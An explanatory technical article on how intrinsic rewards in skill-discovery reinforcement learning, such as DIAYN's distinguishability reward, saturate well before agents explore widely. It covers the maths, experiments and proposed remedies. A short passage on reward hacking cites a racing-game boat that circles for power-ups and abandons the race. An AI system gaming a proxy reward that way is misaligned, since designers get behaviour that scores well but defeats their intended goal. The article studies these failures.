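# Objective saturation in intrinsic rewards: how a proxy can be fully met before the intended goal is reached

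## Intrinsic rewards, proxies and what saturation means

Objective saturation is a failure in which a reinforcement learning agent earns all the reward available while its behaviour is still far from what the designer wanted. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. An agent stands in a grid of 10 by 10 squares and has four behaviours to learn. It has no task, and its reward depends only on how easily an observer who sees its square can tell which behaviour it is running. The agent can earn the maximum reward by stepping to a different neighbouring square for each behaviour. The observer then guesses right every time, but the agent has reached only four of the hundred squares.

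The designer wants behaviours that will be useful later, which in a grid means behaviours that lead to different and distant parts of it. This is the intended goal, what the designer wants the behaviour to achieve, whether or not any reward measures it. How well the observer can guess is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the agent optimises in place of the goal. The grid example is a theoretical argument. It proves that the agent can reach the proxy's maximum with little effort, but not whether a real learner would settle there.

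### States, policies and returns

At each moment the environment is in some state s, such as the agent's square on a grid or the joint angles of a robot. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state. After an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from then on. Usually each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

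Policy gradient methods search for such a policy in small steps. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The agent runs an episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action to get the return G, and changes θ in proportion to G × ∇ log π(a|s), where the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable. Actions followed by high returns become more probable. Because the probabilities in each state sum to one, an action can become more probable only if others become less so, and the expected update depends only on the differences between returns. Adding 10 to every return leaves it unchanged. Implementations therefore subtract a baseline from the return, commonly the return that the policy expects from that state. The result, called the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual choice.

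### Training without a task reward

Most applications use a reward written for a particular task. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons for learning without one, as its method, DIAYN, does. A reward that arrives only at a goal state gives the agent no information until it reaches that state by chance. When people have to judge the behaviour, their judgements cost far more than running the simulator. It is hard to write a reward function that produces the intended behaviour, and in an unfamiliar environment the designer may not know which tasks to set.

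The substitute is an intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own experience rather than on success at a given task. Laskin and colleagues sort the methods into three families. One rewards the errors or uncertainty of a predictive model, so the agent seeks out what it cannot yet predict. Another rewards visiting states evenly. The third, skill discovery, rewards a repertoire of different behaviours, and researchers have analysed saturation most closely in this family.

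Agents learn skills to prepare for later tasks. In the benchmark that Laskin and colleagues used, an agent trains for two million steps on intrinsic reward alone and then has 100,000 steps to learn each of twelve tasks with a simulated walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that scored best on a task and trained it further. They also used skills for imitation learning and as building blocks for a higher-level controller, which picks a skill instead of a single movement, so a long task requires only a few decisions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes the same two-phase arrangement in the hierarchical experiments of two more recent methods, METRA and Contrastive Successor Features, though its own system, Wayfarer, learns its skills and its task together. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised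 Learning* (2026) aims to produce reusable skills for walking robots.

These uses determine the intended goal. A controller can only combine the skills it has, and four skills that each move one square add nothing to the agent's elementary moves. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore ask that each skill be distinct and that the skills together explore large parts of the state space. The second requirement concerns state coverage, the share of reachable states that a set of behaviours visits.

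### Entropy, mutual information and the discriminator

Distinctness is the easier of the two to measure, usually with a quantity from information theory. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If its outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325 nats, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has zero entropy. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes mutual information as the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another.

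Suppose an agent in a corridor has two behaviours, and a fair coin decides which one it runs. Before seeing the agent's position, an observer has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about which behaviour is running. If one behaviour always steps left and the other always steps right, seeing the position removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between behaviour and position is 0.693 nats. If each behaviour steps in its usual direction only 90% of the time, 0.325 nats of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. At 99% it is 0.637 nats, so perfect reliability would add only 0.056. The calculation does not include distance, so ten steps left against ten steps right scores the same 0.693 nats as one step left against one step right.

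In skill discovery the two variables are a code z, which selects the behaviour, and the state s. The policy takes the code as an extra input, π(a|s, z), and a skill is the behaviour that this policy shows when z keeps one fixed value. With capital letters for the variables, there are two equivalent ways to write the mutual information:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The first form is high when the codes vary and each state identifies its code. The second is high when the states vary overall but each skill's own states are predictable. In the 10 by 10 grid, with four equally frequent codes and one square for each, both forms equal log 4, or 1.386 nats. Laskin and colleagues point out that an agent trained on the second form will probably roam at first, because that form directly rewards varied states, but can still end on the four neighbouring squares.

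Computing H(Z|S) exactly would require the true probability of every code in every state. DIAYN therefore trains a discriminator q(z|s), a model that predicts from a state which skill the agent was running. At the start of each episode, the program draws a code at random, each with the same probability p(z), and the agent keeps it until the episode ends. The discriminator learns from the resulting pairs of states and codes, and the policy receives the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z) at each step. With four skills, a discriminator that cannot tell them apart assigns each a probability of one quarter, and the reward is zero. If it assigns the correct skill a probability of one, the reward is log 4. Better predictions raise the score of both the policy and the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues let the discriminator see states but not actions, because an outside observer cannot see an action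 that has no effect, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that does not move. Distinguishability is therefore how reliably one can infer the skill from the states it visits.

### The three conditions

Saturation is the condition in which a proxy is at or near its maximum, so that it no longer favours behaviours that serve the intended goal better. It requires all of the following:

1. The proxy has a maximum.
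2. Behaviour within easy reach attains that maximum, or nearly attains it.
3. The intended goal still ranks the behaviours that attain it, some above others.

A maximum in an intrinsic reward is harmless by itself. For example, an agent rewarded for its distance from the starting square of a finite grid can reach a maximum reward. But the agent must cross the grid to get there, and by then it has done much of what the designer wanted.

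The behaviours an agent can easily reach depend on where it starts, how it learns and what the environment permits. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. Even so, they reported simulated robots that learned to run, hop and flip. Laskin and colleagues trained DIAYN on a different set of simulated bodies and got skills that froze in different, easily distinguished poses. They attribute the discrepancy to the simulators. In OpenAI Gym, which Eysenbach and colleagues used, an episode ends when the robot loses its balance, which leaks information about the task. In DeepMind Control, every episode runs for 1,000 steps. Laskin and colleagues tested this explanation on a one-legged hopper, using an agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step. In Gym it collected more task reward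 than DIAYN did, and in DeepMind Control both collected almost none. Some of the apparent success of distinguishability as a proxy was therefore due to the simulator.

Saturation is a failure only if some of the tied behaviours serve the goal better than others. If the designer had wanted only four signals that an observer could tell apart, the four neighbouring squares would be a complete success. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sets of four skills in a small maze. In one set, each skill occupies a single square. In the other, each skill divides its time equally between two squares that no other skill visits. The single-square set has a state entropy of log 4 and no uncertainty within a skill, so its mutual information is log 4. The two-square set has a state entropy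 of log 8 and log 2 of uncertainty within each skill, so its mutual information is also log 4. The proxy therefore gives both sets the same score, although the second covers twice as many squares.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Laskin and colleagues defend mutual information as an objective and attribute the problem to how earlier methods estimated it and how few skills they used. They acknowledge that their remedy also has a limit, since with a hundred skills in a hundred squares, an agent could memorise a table that matches each skill to a square. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) attributes the problem to the objective itself, which gives no incentive to explore further once the skills are distinct. The maze example favours this second view, because both of the tied cases have the same number of skills.

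Saturation is related to a formal concept from work on reward hacking, in which optimising a proxy lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it turns some strict preferences into ties, never reverses a preference and never breaks a tie. Saturation also consists of lost distinctions, but only those at the top of the proxy's scale matter, and the top must be easy to reach. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order to the owner, so hacking in the paper's sense cannot occur. The proxy can still saturate, because a robot that has cleaned the attic and the bedroom has the maximum proxy reward and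 no reason to clean the kitchen.

### Why learning stalls or drifts

Suppose that in some state every action leads to the same return c. The expected policy gradient update there is the average of c × ∇ log π(a|s) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. Since π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, this average is c times the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. The expected update is therefore zero for any c, whether every action earns the maximum return or nothing.

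Individual updates can be nonzero because the agent estimates the gradient from samples. Without a baseline, each update makes the sampled action more probable, and these changes cancel only on average, so the parameters drift. This drift can undo progress as easily as make it. If a set of skills happens to spread over half the grid, the proxy gives no extra reward for the wider coverage, and no gradient restores it if the skills shrink again. With an accurate baseline, every advantage is zero and the parameters don't change. Below the exact maximum, some gradient remains, but it favours slightly more reliable guesses, as with the last 0.056 nats in the corridor, and these need not involve going anywhere new.

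Other terms in the objective can then guide learning. DIAYN adds a small reward for choosing actions randomly. Eysenbach and colleagues relied on it to push skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near other skills will enter their states and become hard to recognise. The frozen poses do not refute this, because Laskin and colleagues ran all their methods on DDPG, a learning algorithm whose objective has no such term.

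Three other failures also leave an agent short of its goal. When a reward is too sparse to find, the agent never receives it and so cannot learn from it, and the reward stays at its minimum. A reward can also be lower for new behaviour than for familiar behaviour, as *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates for skill discovery. The gradient is then nonzero but discourages exploration. In over-optimisation, the proxy keeps rising while performance on the intended goal gets worse. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups and abandons the race.

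## Why a distinguishability reward has a maximum that small differences attain

The reward in DIAYN has a maximum that depends only on the number of skills. Two skills reach it as soon as they stop visiting the same states, no matter how close one skill's states are to the other's.

### How DIAYN trains its skills

In each episode, DIAYN draws a code z from N equally likely codes, runs the policy with that code, rewards the policy with log q(z|s) − log p(z) in every state s it reaches, and updates both the policy and the discriminator q.

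Eysenbach and colleagues update the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards random actions. The full objective is therefore

I(S; Z) + α H(A|S, Z)

where H(A|S, Z) is the entropy of a skill's actions in a given state and α is the weight of that term. They used α = 0.1. Because the discriminator only approximates the true probability of each code, the average of log q(z|s) − log p(z) is at most the mutual information I(S; Z). The two are equal when the discriminator's probabilities are exactly right.

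The codes keep their equal probabilities throughout training. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control (VIC), also learned how often to use each code. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried this, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten, because the method came to sample a few codes much more often than the rest.

The term −log p(z) adds log N to the reward at every step, whatever the agent does, so it matters only where the agent can end the episode. Without this term, every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. The term makes each extra step add to the return as long as the discriminator does better than chance. The simulated hopper's episode ends when it falls, so the term gives the agent a reason to keep the hopper upright. Once the skills are perfectly distinguishable, the DIAYN reward is a constant log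 N. This helps explain why a constant reward did so well in Laskin and colleagues' hopper test.

### The ceiling of log N

A probability cannot exceed one, so log q(z|s) cannot exceed zero. The reward is therefore at most −log(1/N), which equals log N. With ten skills the ceiling is 2.303 nats, and the agent gets very close to it before the discriminator is certain:

| Probability assigned to the correct skill | Reward with ten skills, in nats |
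|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 |
| 50% | 1.609 |
| 90% | 2.197 |
| 99% | 2.293 |
| 100% | 2.303 |

Raising the discriminator's confidence from chance to 50% adds 1.609 nats to the per-step reward, while raising it from 99% to certainty adds 0.010. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent whose skills the discriminator recognises with 99% confidence earns about 2,293 out of a possible 2,303. Any further change in behaviour, such as walking across the room, could raise that return by no more than half a percent.

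*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) converts the average reward into an effective number of skills by exponentiating it, so an average of 2.293 nats corresponds to 9.9 skills out of ten. This number estimates how many behaviours an observer could tell apart, not how far apart they are. The maximum reward also rises slowly as the designer adds skills, only doubling to 4.605 nats when ten skills become a hundred.

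The ceiling makes the reward a poor measure of progress as well as a poor incentive. One way earlier researchers evaluated methods for generating robot behaviours without task rewards was by the value of the objective itself, which Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) note "usually saturates". Their toolkit for such methods, *Braxlines*, therefore provides separate measures of how much control the agent has gained over each dimension of its environment.

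### Skills that no longer overlap

Mutual information can also be written in terms of where each skill goes. Let ρ(s|z) be the share of its time that skill z spends in state s, and let ρ(s) be the average of these shares over all skills. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s)/Q(s)] measures how much a distribution P differs from a distribution Q, and it is zero when they are the same. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity

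I(S; Z) = average over z of D(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s))

The right-hand side is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the skills' state distributions. It compares each skill with the mixture of all the skills.

Suppose two skills, A and B, are equally likely and share no states. In any state A visits, the mixture's probability is half of A's, because B contributes nothing, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 2. The same holds for B, so both divergences and their average are log 2. The positions of the states don't affect this result. With N equally likely skills that share no states, every ratio is N and the mutual information is log N, its maximum. If two skills do share a state, that state leaves some doubt about which skill produced it, and the mutual information falls below log N.

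Two intervals on a line make this concrete. Skill A spends its time evenly over the positions from 0 to 1, and skill B spends its time evenly over the positions from d to 1 + d. When d is between 0 and 1, they overlap on a stretch of length 1 − d. A position on that stretch is equally likely under either skill, so it leaves ln 2 of uncertainty about the code. A position anywhere else identifies the skill. The remaining uncertainty is (1 − d) ln 2 on average, and subtracting it from the initial ln 2 gives

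I(S; Z) = d ln 2 for 0 ≤ d ≤ 1, and ln 2 for d ≥ 1.

The information is 0.347 nats at d = 0.5 and 0.693 nats at d = 1, and it stays at 0.693 nats at d = 2 and d = 1,000. The average per-step reward is the same. With an accurate discriminator, a skill earns nothing on the overlapping stretch and ln 2 per step elsewhere, and for d up to 1 it spends a fraction d of its time elsewhere. The reward therefore pushes the skills apart, as the designer wants, until d = 1, after which it is flat.

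The distance at which the reward flattens depends on how widely each skill spreads. If each skill covers a stretch of width w instead of 1, the information is (d/w) ln 2 until d reaches w. Two skills that each cover ten metres must be ten metres apart to reach the maximum, while two that each stay within a centimetre need only be a centimetre apart. The agent can therefore raise its reward by moving the skills apart or by narrowing the stretch each one covers, which it can do simply by standing still.

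*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) makes the general point that two distributions can have no overlap even when their skills look much the same. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) raises the related problem that distinguishable skills may never go far from the starting state. In the interval example, the distance-based rewards that both papers favour would keep rising however large d becomes, because the distance between the skills is d.

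### Continuous codes and rescaling

A code need not be one of N labels. It can also be a list of k real numbers, each with a standard normal distribution, so that the agent has a continuous range of skills. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, analyse this case before they propose a distance-based method of their own, LSD. The discriminator now computes a guess μ(s) from the state and treats the true code as normally distributed around the guess, with a variance of 1 in each dimension. Apart from a constant, the reward is

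−½ ‖z − μ(s)‖²

which is highest when the guess is exactly right.

Filling in the constants gives an average reward of k/2 minus half the average squared error. A discriminator that always guesses zero has an average squared error of k, so its average reward is zero. A perfect discriminator gives the maximum of k/2, or 1 nat for a two-dimensional code. The true mutual information has no such limit here, because a continuous state without noise could record the code to any number of decimal places. The limit comes from the discriminator's fixed variance, and the agent trains on this discriminator's reward.

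The agent can reach this ceiling with tiny movements. Suppose that, given a one-dimensional skill code z, the agent bends one joint to 0.01z radians and holds it there. The discriminator can recover z exactly by multiplying the angle by 100. If the agent instead walks 10z metres, the discriminator can divide the distance by ten. Both skills earn the full reward. Park and colleagues give the joint angles of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, as an example of states that the discriminator could simply map to codes.

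Small differences can attain the maximum because rescaling the states, or transforming them in any other reversible way, does not change mutual information. When mutual information is written as H(S) − H(S|Z), stretching every position by a factor c adds log c to both entropies of a continuous state, and the two additions cancel. Methods that optimise this form, such as DADS, therefore have the same weakness. Instead of a discriminator, DADS learns a model of how each skill changes the state.

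Park and colleagues conclude that the objective has infinitely many optima and that training will converge to whichever is easiest to reach, usually a set of simple, static skills. The invariance is a mathematical fact, but the claim about where training ends is a prediction that depends on what is easy for the agent and the discriminator to learn. A network that has not been trained to distinguish angles 0.01 radians apart must first learn to do so, and measurement noise can hide a small difference completely.

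*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) counters this problem by adding noise to the discriminator's input. In its example, a robot arm signals one skill by lifting its hand 9 cm and another by lifting it 10 cm. The discriminator can tell the two apart, but the movements are practically the same. In one policy from the paper, different codes all produced what looked like the same clockwise turn. Noise hides such small differences, so the skills must differ by more. In the interval example, noise would blur both skills and increase the separation needed for full reward, but the reward would still flatten once the separation was much larger than the noise.

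### Do trained agents stay close to where they started?

Park and colleagues tested their prediction with simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They measured the distance between the first and last states of each episode. A state mixes metres, angles and speeds, so they first standardised each dimension using its mean and standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random actions. They trained DIAYN and DADS on the Ant and on HalfCheetah, a running robot that moves only forwards and backwards, for two million episodes of up to 200 steps each. They ran every experiment eight times.

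On both robots, after up to 400 million training steps, the skills from DIAYN and DADS ended closer to their starting states than a random policy did. This measure records only net change, so it would miss a skill that runs in a circle or jumps on the spot. But the Ant's paths across the floor support the same conclusion. With two-dimensional codes, DIAYN and DADS learned to hold different postures in place and did not learn to walk. Park and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues had reported the same phenomenon.

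Scale invariance alone cannot explain this result, because a reward that did not depend on distance would not make trained skills move less than random ones. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to predictability, since a still robot produces nearly the same states each time, which makes its code easier to recover. In the interval example, this corresponds to reducing the width w. A learned discriminator can strengthen the effect because, as *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out, it gives more reward for states it already recognises than for new ones.

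A second experiment suggests that the movement disappears gradually. Park and colleagues trained eight discrete skills for HalfCheetah, then trained a controller to combine them on a course with hurdles. When the skills were learned with DIAYN or DADS, the controller cleared fewer hurdles after two million episodes of skill training than after 500,000. If the agents were already near the maximum reward at 500,000 episodes, the remaining reward gradient favoured stillness.

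### The movement that DIAYN did produce

In the original DIAYN experiments, the skills travelled further than random ones on all three robots, the opposite of what Park and colleagues measured on two of them. Eysenbach and colleagues trained HalfCheetah without any task reward, and it learned to run forwards and backwards, do backflips and slide along on its nose. In most of its skills, it kept moving instead of settling into a pose. A one-legged hopper learned to hop in both directions, and the Ant learned to walk in several directions, turn on the spot and flip onto its back.

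Eysenbach and colleagues also scored each skill on its robot's benchmark task, which was always to move forwards quickly. On the hopper, DIAYN skills that hopped or stood for a whole episode scored at least 1,000, and skills that fell at once scored less than 100. Standard algorithms that train directly on the task reward score between 1,000 and 3,000 there. The task reward includes a bonus for staying alive, so the Ant gets roughly 1,000 for doing nothing, and none of its skills scored above 1,000. Most Ant skills walked in arcs, which did not help much on a task that rewards going straight ahead.

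Two further experiments show that DIAYN can learn much more than a small twitch. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Some DIAYN skills learned to do this and escaped, although the agent never received a reward for escaping. In another environment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The skills could hardly differ inside the hallway, so they all walked out of it and then separated in the room. Because the agent maximises the total reward over an episode, it will pass through states that earn nothing to reach states that earn more.

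A distinguishability reward leads to exploration when the agent cannot make its skills distinguishable where it is, which is why the agent in the hallway had to leave. With a joint it could bend to a different angle for each skill, it could have earned the full reward without leaving.

The conflict between the two sets of robot experiments has several possible causes. Eysenbach and colleagues used discrete codes and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, while the static Ant postures came from continuous codes and episodes of 200 steps. The largest difference is the amount of training, since the runs that Eysenbach and colleagues plotted lasted at most a million steps. In a run with 20 skills on HalfCheetah, the discriminator's score rose throughout training, so the reward had not yet saturated. The skills may have moved a lot because the agent was still learning to separate them. The hurdle experiment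 supports this explanation, because it used discrete codes and varied only the amount of training. No experiment has varied the other factors one at a time on the same robot.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tried having the discriminator predict the code from only part of the state, some function f(s) such as the position of the Ant's centre of mass. The Ant can then no longer make its skills distinguishable by bending a leg and must move its body. They tested this on a course where the Ant had to visit the corners of a four-metre square in a fixed order, earning one point for each. A controller that combined skills learned this way did better than one that used ordinary DIAYN skills.

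This restriction changes which differences count, but the maximum reward is still log N. Two skills that occupy neighbouring patches of floor can still earn all of it. Park and colleagues add that the designer must know in advance which coordinates matter, and that an agent judged only by its position gets no reward for learning skills such as turning or flipping. The designer has already decided that the robot should travel, so some of the robot's movement comes from this choice and not from the reward for distinguishability.

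### Random actions as a remedy

Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference is enough to make skills distinguishable, and they used the entropy term α H(A|S, Z) to address this. Skills that act randomly must stay further apart to remain recognisable. In the interval example, the entropy term increases the width w, so the reward flattens at a larger separation.

They tested the effect with a point that moved around a square box. With a small weight α on randomness, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. A larger α made each skill cover more ground. When α was larger still, the skills overlapped and the discriminator could not tell them apart. The weight therefore has to suit the environment, because randomness spreads the skills but also makes them harder to recognise.

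Eysenbach and colleagues also analyze mathematically an agent that moves up, down, left or right on an N by N grid (N is now the length of a side) and stays in place if it tries to leave. They assume episodes last long enough for each skill's visits to settle into a stable pattern. They consider two skills, one spread evenly over the top half of the grid and the other over the bottom half. Every square identifies its skill, so the mutual information is log 2, the maximum. This even division is therefore an optimum when the entropy term is left out.

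With the entropy term, the division is almost optimal. A skill can choose freely among its four actions except along the border, where it must avoid stepping into the other skill's half. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that this lowers the average action entropy by log 4/(2N), or 0.069 nats on a 10 by 10 grid, and the loss shrinks as the grid grows. Because only the border restricts actions, DIAYN favours divisions with short borders, such as a split at a doorway between two rooms.

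The proof does not establish the claim in the paper's main text that the even division is the unique optimum. Without the entropy term, the claim is false, because two skills that each stay in a different corner also have a mutual information of log 2, although they cover only two squares out of a hundred.

Only the entropy term separates these two solutions. In a corner, two of the four actions push against a wall and leave the agent where it is, so a skill that stays there can still choose randomly between them, with an action entropy of log 2. With α = 0.1, the total objective is 0.693 + 0.069 = 0.762 nats for the corner skills and 0.693 + 0.132 = 0.825 nats for the skills that divide the grid. Dividing the grid scores higher, but by only 0.063 nats.

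In other environments the entropy term does not break the tie at all. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for an agent with two skills and three possible first moves. One move reveals an unknown bit of information about the environment. The other two lead to separate states and reveal nothing. After its first move the agent stays in the same state, so it can act at random without lowering its reward. The maximum of the DIAYN objective is log 2 + α log 3 for every positive α.

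The agent can reach this maximum without reading the bit, by sending each skill to a different uninformative state. It can also reach it if one skill always reads the bit and the other never does. The two skills cannot both read it, because they would end up in the same state and the discriminator could not separate them. The overall probability of reading the bit can therefore lie anywhere between zero and one half, and the objective is equal across this range. These solutions differ greatly in value to a designer who wants the agent to learn about its environment. The proof concerns exact optima and does not show which one training would find.

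### Why the Ant still froze

The static Ant postures appeared even with the entropy term. Park and colleagues also trained DIAYN with soft actor-critic. For each method, they searched over entropy weights from 0.003 to 1 and an automatically adjusted weight. They used the automatically adjusted weight for DIAYN with two-dimensional codes on the Ant.

The grid argument probably fails on the Ant because random actions don't carry it far. On a grid, each action moves the agent one square, and a long series of random actions carries it over a wide area. The Ant has to coordinate its legs over many steps to walk anywhere. Random pushes at its joints largely cancel out, and they can disrupt a walk that has already begun. The term H(A|S, Z) rewards variety in the actions, whether or not they change the robot's position. The Ant can therefore earn much of this term with a posture that survives random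 pushes and remains easy to recognise.

The Ant also has many more ways to signal its skill than an agent on an empty grid, where the discriminator sees only the agent's square. The Ant's observation in the DIAYN experiments had 111 dimensions, including the eight angles of its leg joints. If each joint could take two recognisable positions, there would be 2⁸ = 256 postures, and four joints would be enough to distinguish sixteen skills. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) still lists redundant or locally confined skills as a known weakness of mutual information methods in high-dimensional state spaces. *SCALAR* (2026) likewise describes skills that differ only subtly once a classifier can separate them perfectly.

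A designer would need to add a very large number of skills to use up the easy postures. If each of the Ant's eight joints had ten recognisable positions, there would be 100 million postures, and an agent with fewer skills than that could still give each skill its own posture.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine examine the extreme case, in which the algorithm can assign probabilities to all possible policies. They prove that maximising mutual information then produces skills whose average state distribution is the best starting point for adapting to the worst possible reward function, given an idealised form of adaptation. Each skill is also optimal for some reward function, but this is a weak guarantee of usefulness, because holding a particular pose is optimal if the reward is given only for that pose. They also prove that the skills generally do not include an optimal policy for every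 task, no matter how many the algorithm learns, and that beyond a certain number, new skills only duplicate existing ones.

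## How the learned discriminator discourages new states

Skills can also fail to spread while their reward is still far below log N. The discriminator learns only from states the agent has visited, so it may guess the skill poorly in a new state, which gives the agent a low reward. The agent then has a reason to stay in familiar states, whereas under saturation new and familiar states give the same reward and it only lacks a reason to explore.

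### The reward in a state no skill has visited

Campos and colleagues calculate this penalty for N equally likely skills. They assume that the discriminator is exactly right wherever it has data, so q(z|s) is the share of visits to s that skill z made. The reward is log q(z|s) + log N. If only one skill visits s, its share is 1 and it earns log N. If no skill has visited s, the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so they assume that the discriminator gives every skill the same probability, 1/N. The reward is then log(1/N) + log N = 0.

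The other form of the mutual information, H(S) − H(S|Z), leads to the same two values. The reward is then log ρ(s|z) minus the logarithm of the average of ρ(s|z′) over all skills, which equals

log N − log(1 + Σ ρ(s|z′)/ρ(s|z))

where the sum runs over the other N − 1 skills. If only skill z visits s, every ratio is zero and the reward is log N. If no skill visits s, every ratio is zero divided by zero. Campos and colleagues add the same tiny number to every term, so each ratio becomes 1, the sum is N − 1, and the reward is log N − log N = 0.

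With ten skills, the reward can therefore be 2.303 nats per step in a familiar state, but it is zero in a new one. A skill that the discriminator always recognises receives 115 nats over a 50-step episode. If it spends the last 20 steps in states that no skill has visited, it receives only 69 nats. The policy gradient then makes the actions that led to those states less probable.

The reward of zero in a new state depends on the assumption that the discriminator gives every skill equal probability when it has no data. Campos and colleagues also consider a discriminator with an extra class for states that belong to no skill. In a new state, this discriminator would give the correct skill a probability near zero, and the reward would fall towards minus infinity.

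Many familiar states give a reward of less than log N. With ten skills, if other skills visit a state so often that the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of only 2%, the reward is −1.609 nats, and a new state would give a higher one. At the start of training, a discriminator that guesses at chance everywhere does not penalise new states. The penalty grows as the skills become recognisable, and it is largest for a skill that already receives the full reward.

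The penalty is also temporary. If a skill kept returning to a new state that no other skill visits, the discriminator would learn to recognise the skill there, and the reward would rise to log N. But the skill may already have earned log N in familiar states, so even without the penalty, the new state would offer no more reward than they did.

### Discriminators that guess confidently without data

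A neural network discriminator does not necessarily give every skill equal probability in states where it has no data. Suppose one skill walks left in a corridor and another walks right, and neither has gone further than 1 metre. At position x, the discriminator gives the right-hand skill a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At 1 metre, this probability is 88% and the skill's reward is 0.566 nats. At 5 metres, where no skill has been, the probability is more than 99.99% and the reward is 0.693 nats. This discriminator therefore encourages the agent to go further, until the reward levels off at log 2.

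Plots by Campos and colleagues show real models extrapolating in this way. They trained agents with ten skills in a maze of several rooms, and most skills stayed in the first room. When they plotted the trained discriminator's output over the whole maze, it showed a separate region for each skill, and these regions extended into parts of the maze that the agent had never visited. A skill only had to enter its own region to earn the maximum reward. By the end of training, the reward had saturated without penalizing novelty, since unvisited states in a skill's region earned about as much as visited ones.

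A second agent used the other form of the mutual information and modeled where each skill goes with a bell-shaped distribution. For some skills, the reward was highest at a point the agent had never reached. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their analysis and attribute it to the assumption of a bell shape.

Both plots show the end of training, so a penalty could still have kept the agents in the first room earlier. The derivation fits best when the discriminator is a table with a separate entry for each state, because a table does not extrapolate between states.

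### A bonus for disagreement

DISDAIN, the method in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, rewards the agent for visiting states where the discriminator lacks data. A discriminator's prediction for a state can be uncertain for two reasons. Several skills may visit the state equally often, in which case more data will not help and the policy has to change. Or the discriminator may have been trained on too few visits to the state, in which case more visits will help. A single discriminator may assign a probability near 1/N in either case, so the reward based on that probability does not distinguish them.

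DISDAIN therefore trains several discriminators that start from different random parameters. Where they have plenty of data, they come to agree, even if they agree only that two skills are equally likely. Where they have little data, they can still differ. The bonus is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. With two discriminators and two skills, it works out as follows:

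| Probability of skill A, first discriminator | Probability of skill A, second discriminator | Entropy of the average, in nats | Average entropy, in nats | Bonus, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The agent receives this bonus, multiplied by a weight, on top of the usual reward, which now uses the average of the discriminators' predictions.

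The first test was Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares in which the agent starts in the top left corner and has 20 steps per episode. The discriminators received only the last square of each episode. The agent could end on any of 103 squares, and it had 128 codes, more than enough to give each square its own skill. Without a bonus, agents never exceeded 30 effective skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, and the best runs reached about 90. These figures come from the ten best of 20 runs for each method. The discriminators were tables, so this setting closely matches the assumptions behind the log N and zero calculation.

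Using two discriminators without the bonus helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the bonus. A simpler bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has ended an episode on a given square, worked about as well as DISDAIN. An agent that can count its visits to each state has little need for a bonus based on disagreement.

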